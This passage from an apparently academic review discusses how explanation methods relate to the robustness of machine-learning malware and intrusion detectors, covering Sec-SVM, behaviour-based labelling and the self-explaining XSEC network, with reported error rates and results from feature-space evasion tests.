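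Demontis and colleagues used this idea in Sec-SVM, the modified DREBIN detector that Pierazzi and colleagues later attacked. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, give its training rule:

minimise ½ Σ *w*ₖ² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*h*(*x*ᵢ)), with *l*ₖ ≤ *w*ₖ ≤ *u*ₖ.

The first sum penalises large weights, and the second penalises training apps on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. *C* sets the balance between them. An ordinary linear SVM uses the same two sums, but Sec-SVM adds the limits *l*ₖ and *u*ₖ on each weight.

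Spreading weight evenly across features can be worse against an attacker who changes many features at once. Suppose one detector with 100 features has a single weight of 1 and the rest are zero, while another has 100 weights of 0.1, so the squares of the weights add up to 1 in both. Changing one feature by 1 moves the first detector's score by up to 1 and the second's by only 0.1. Changing all 100 by 1 still moves the first score by only 1, but moves the second by up to 10. This may help explain why Sec-SVM gave little protection when Pierazzi and colleagues inserted whole pieces of code, which each added many features. Sec-SVM also missed more malware than plain DREBIN before any attack.

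Melis and colleagues asked whether attributions could show how robust a detector is without attacking it. If a detector's attributions are concentrated on a few features, an attacker may need only a few changes to evade it. They trained five kinds of detector, including Sec-SVM and a non-linear one, on two collections of Android apps with DREBIN's features. They attacked each detector by adding increasing numbers of features to malicious apps' vectors and recorded how well it still detected them, then measured how evenly its attributions were spread.

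Melis and colleagues found that the evenness of the attributions was strongly related to robustness when they used integrated gradients or "Gradient\*Input", which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. Plain gradients were unreliable. A likely reason is that a linear detector's gradient is its list of weights, which is the same for every app, and DREBIN has more than a million features. Multiplying by the feature's value leaves only the features the app contains. The researchers computed the attributions on harmless apps and altered malware, which contain the kinds of feature an attacker would add.

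This is the most direct evidence so far that an explanation can measure part of the semantic gap. A developer could use it to compare several detectors with little effort, then attack the most promising ones. But Melis and colleagues found the relationship only "under some circumstances", and five kinds of detector are a small sample, especially since one was designed to have evenly spread weights. Their attack also changed vectors rather than apps, and they measured effort by the number of features added, a measure that had overstated Sec-SVM's robustness against real apps.

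Evenness also doesn't measure whether the features make sense. A detector could spread its weight over a thousand section names and timestamps and score very well on evenness. An analyst would still say that it relied on the wrong features, and an attacker with a tool that changed all those names and timestamps at once might evade it easily.

### Labels that name behaviour

The repairs so far keep "malicious" or "harmless" as the training label. Smith and colleagues think this is part of the problem, because a model need not learn what a program does if it can predict the label from something simpler. They instead labelled malware with behaviours that an analyst could check against the file, such as stealing passwords from a web browser or disabling security tools.

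The labels came from published threat reports on seven malware families, and every file in a family got the same ones. To test whether a model had learned the behaviours themselves, it was trained on six families and then used to predict which of 56 behaviours the seventh had. The better of the two models, a version of MalConv first trained on EMBER, had an accuracy of 57% to 84%, but it did worse than a rule that ignored the file and predicted every behaviour that most of the training files had.

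With so few families, the labels could hardly separate behaviour from family. If only one family steals passwords, any feature that identifies the family also predicts password theft perfectly. Smith and colleagues examined 7,600 features and found that only 70 had a correlation above 0.7 with any behaviour. Of these, 64 were counts of short byte sequences, which may be fragments of text that members of one family share. The model could therefore have learned 56 shortcuts in place of the original one.

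Larger collections should help. Košťál and Jureček note that many files in EMBER2024 have behaviour labels as well as family labels. A model trained on files from hundreds of families would be more likely to learn what password stealers have in common. But better labels can't make up for features that don't record behaviour, so Smith and colleagues want datasets with more behaviour-based features as well as new labels. An attacker could still hide a behaviour from the extraction software, and each behaviour would need its own test against evasion.

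### Models that produce their own explanations

LIME and SHAP explain a model from the outside and may describe it inaccurately. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) presents XSEC, a neural network that classifies an input and explains the classification in the same calculation.

During training, XSEC learns ten prototypes, or typical patterns, for each class. Each prototype has a mask, which is a list of ones and zeros that selects the features it may use. For a new input, the network takes the features that a mask selects, converts them into an internal list of numbers, and measures the distance *d* between this list and the prototype. The similarity is

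*s* = log[(*d*² + 1) ÷ (*d*² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last layer combines the similarities into a score for each class. To explain the result, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class and adds up their masks, each multiplied by its similarity.

If XSEC's masks contain only ones and zeros, a feature that no mask selects can't affect the verdict. LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this. But XSEC still processes the selected features with an ordinary neural network, so its explanation doesn't show how their values affected the result. The explanation also leaves out prototypes of the other classes, which can lower the winning class's score.

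The table compares its errors with those of the most accurate of four other kinds of network on each task.

| Task | XSEC errors | Best other network's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF documents | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| Phishing websites | 6.15% | 3.55% |
| Network intrusion | 0.85% | 0.53% |
| Windows malware families | 5.21% | 3.44% |
| Types of network attack | 0.08% | 0.00% |

Shreekumar and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, and it is less than three percentage points on every task. But XSEC made seven times as many errors on PDF documents. It also flagged 7.1% of legitimate websites as phishing, compared with 3.1% for the most accurate network. The extra false alarms could easily take up more of an analyst's time than the explanations save.

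The only adversarial tests of XSEC used the phishing data, and they changed website features rather than real websites. Under the stronger of two attacks, 5.75% of attempts succeeded with the smallest changes allowed and 52.15% with the largest, so a network that provides explanations may still be wrong about half the time under attack. ProtoPNet, an older prototype-based network, did worse under the same attack, at 6.80% and 84.15%. With the largest changes allowed, the weaker attack succeeded slightly more often against XSEC (46.95%) than against ProtoPNet (41.45%).

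Shreekumar and colleagues also tried to change the explanation without changing the verdict. XSEC's altered explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.754 to the originals, compared with 0.131 for LIME's. XSEC's explanations were much more stable in this test, but they say the result doesn't establish general robustness against attackers who adapt to the method.

One example from Shreekumar and colleagues shows that the explanations are useful but leave work for the developer. On the network intrusion data, XSEC gave high importance to the lowest "time to live" of the packets in a connection, a number that limits how many network devices a packet can pass through. Most harmless connections in the data had a value of 31, while malicious ones often had higher values. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern is specific to the dataset. The pattern contributed to XSEC's mistakes,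 such as classifying a malicious connection with a value of 31 as harmless and flagging a harmless one with a value of 254.

LIME and SHAP ranked the feature lower, but they were explaining a different network, which may have relied on it less. Shreekumar and colleagues count its prominence in XSEC's explanations as a success because it separates the classes in their data. Developers should view it more as they would the folder names in the registry data. The sender of a packet chooses its initial time to live, so an attacker may be able to imitate the value seen in harmless traffic. The researchers don't report retraining XSEC without the feature or testing it on traffic from another network, which would show whether the explanation had led to a better detector.
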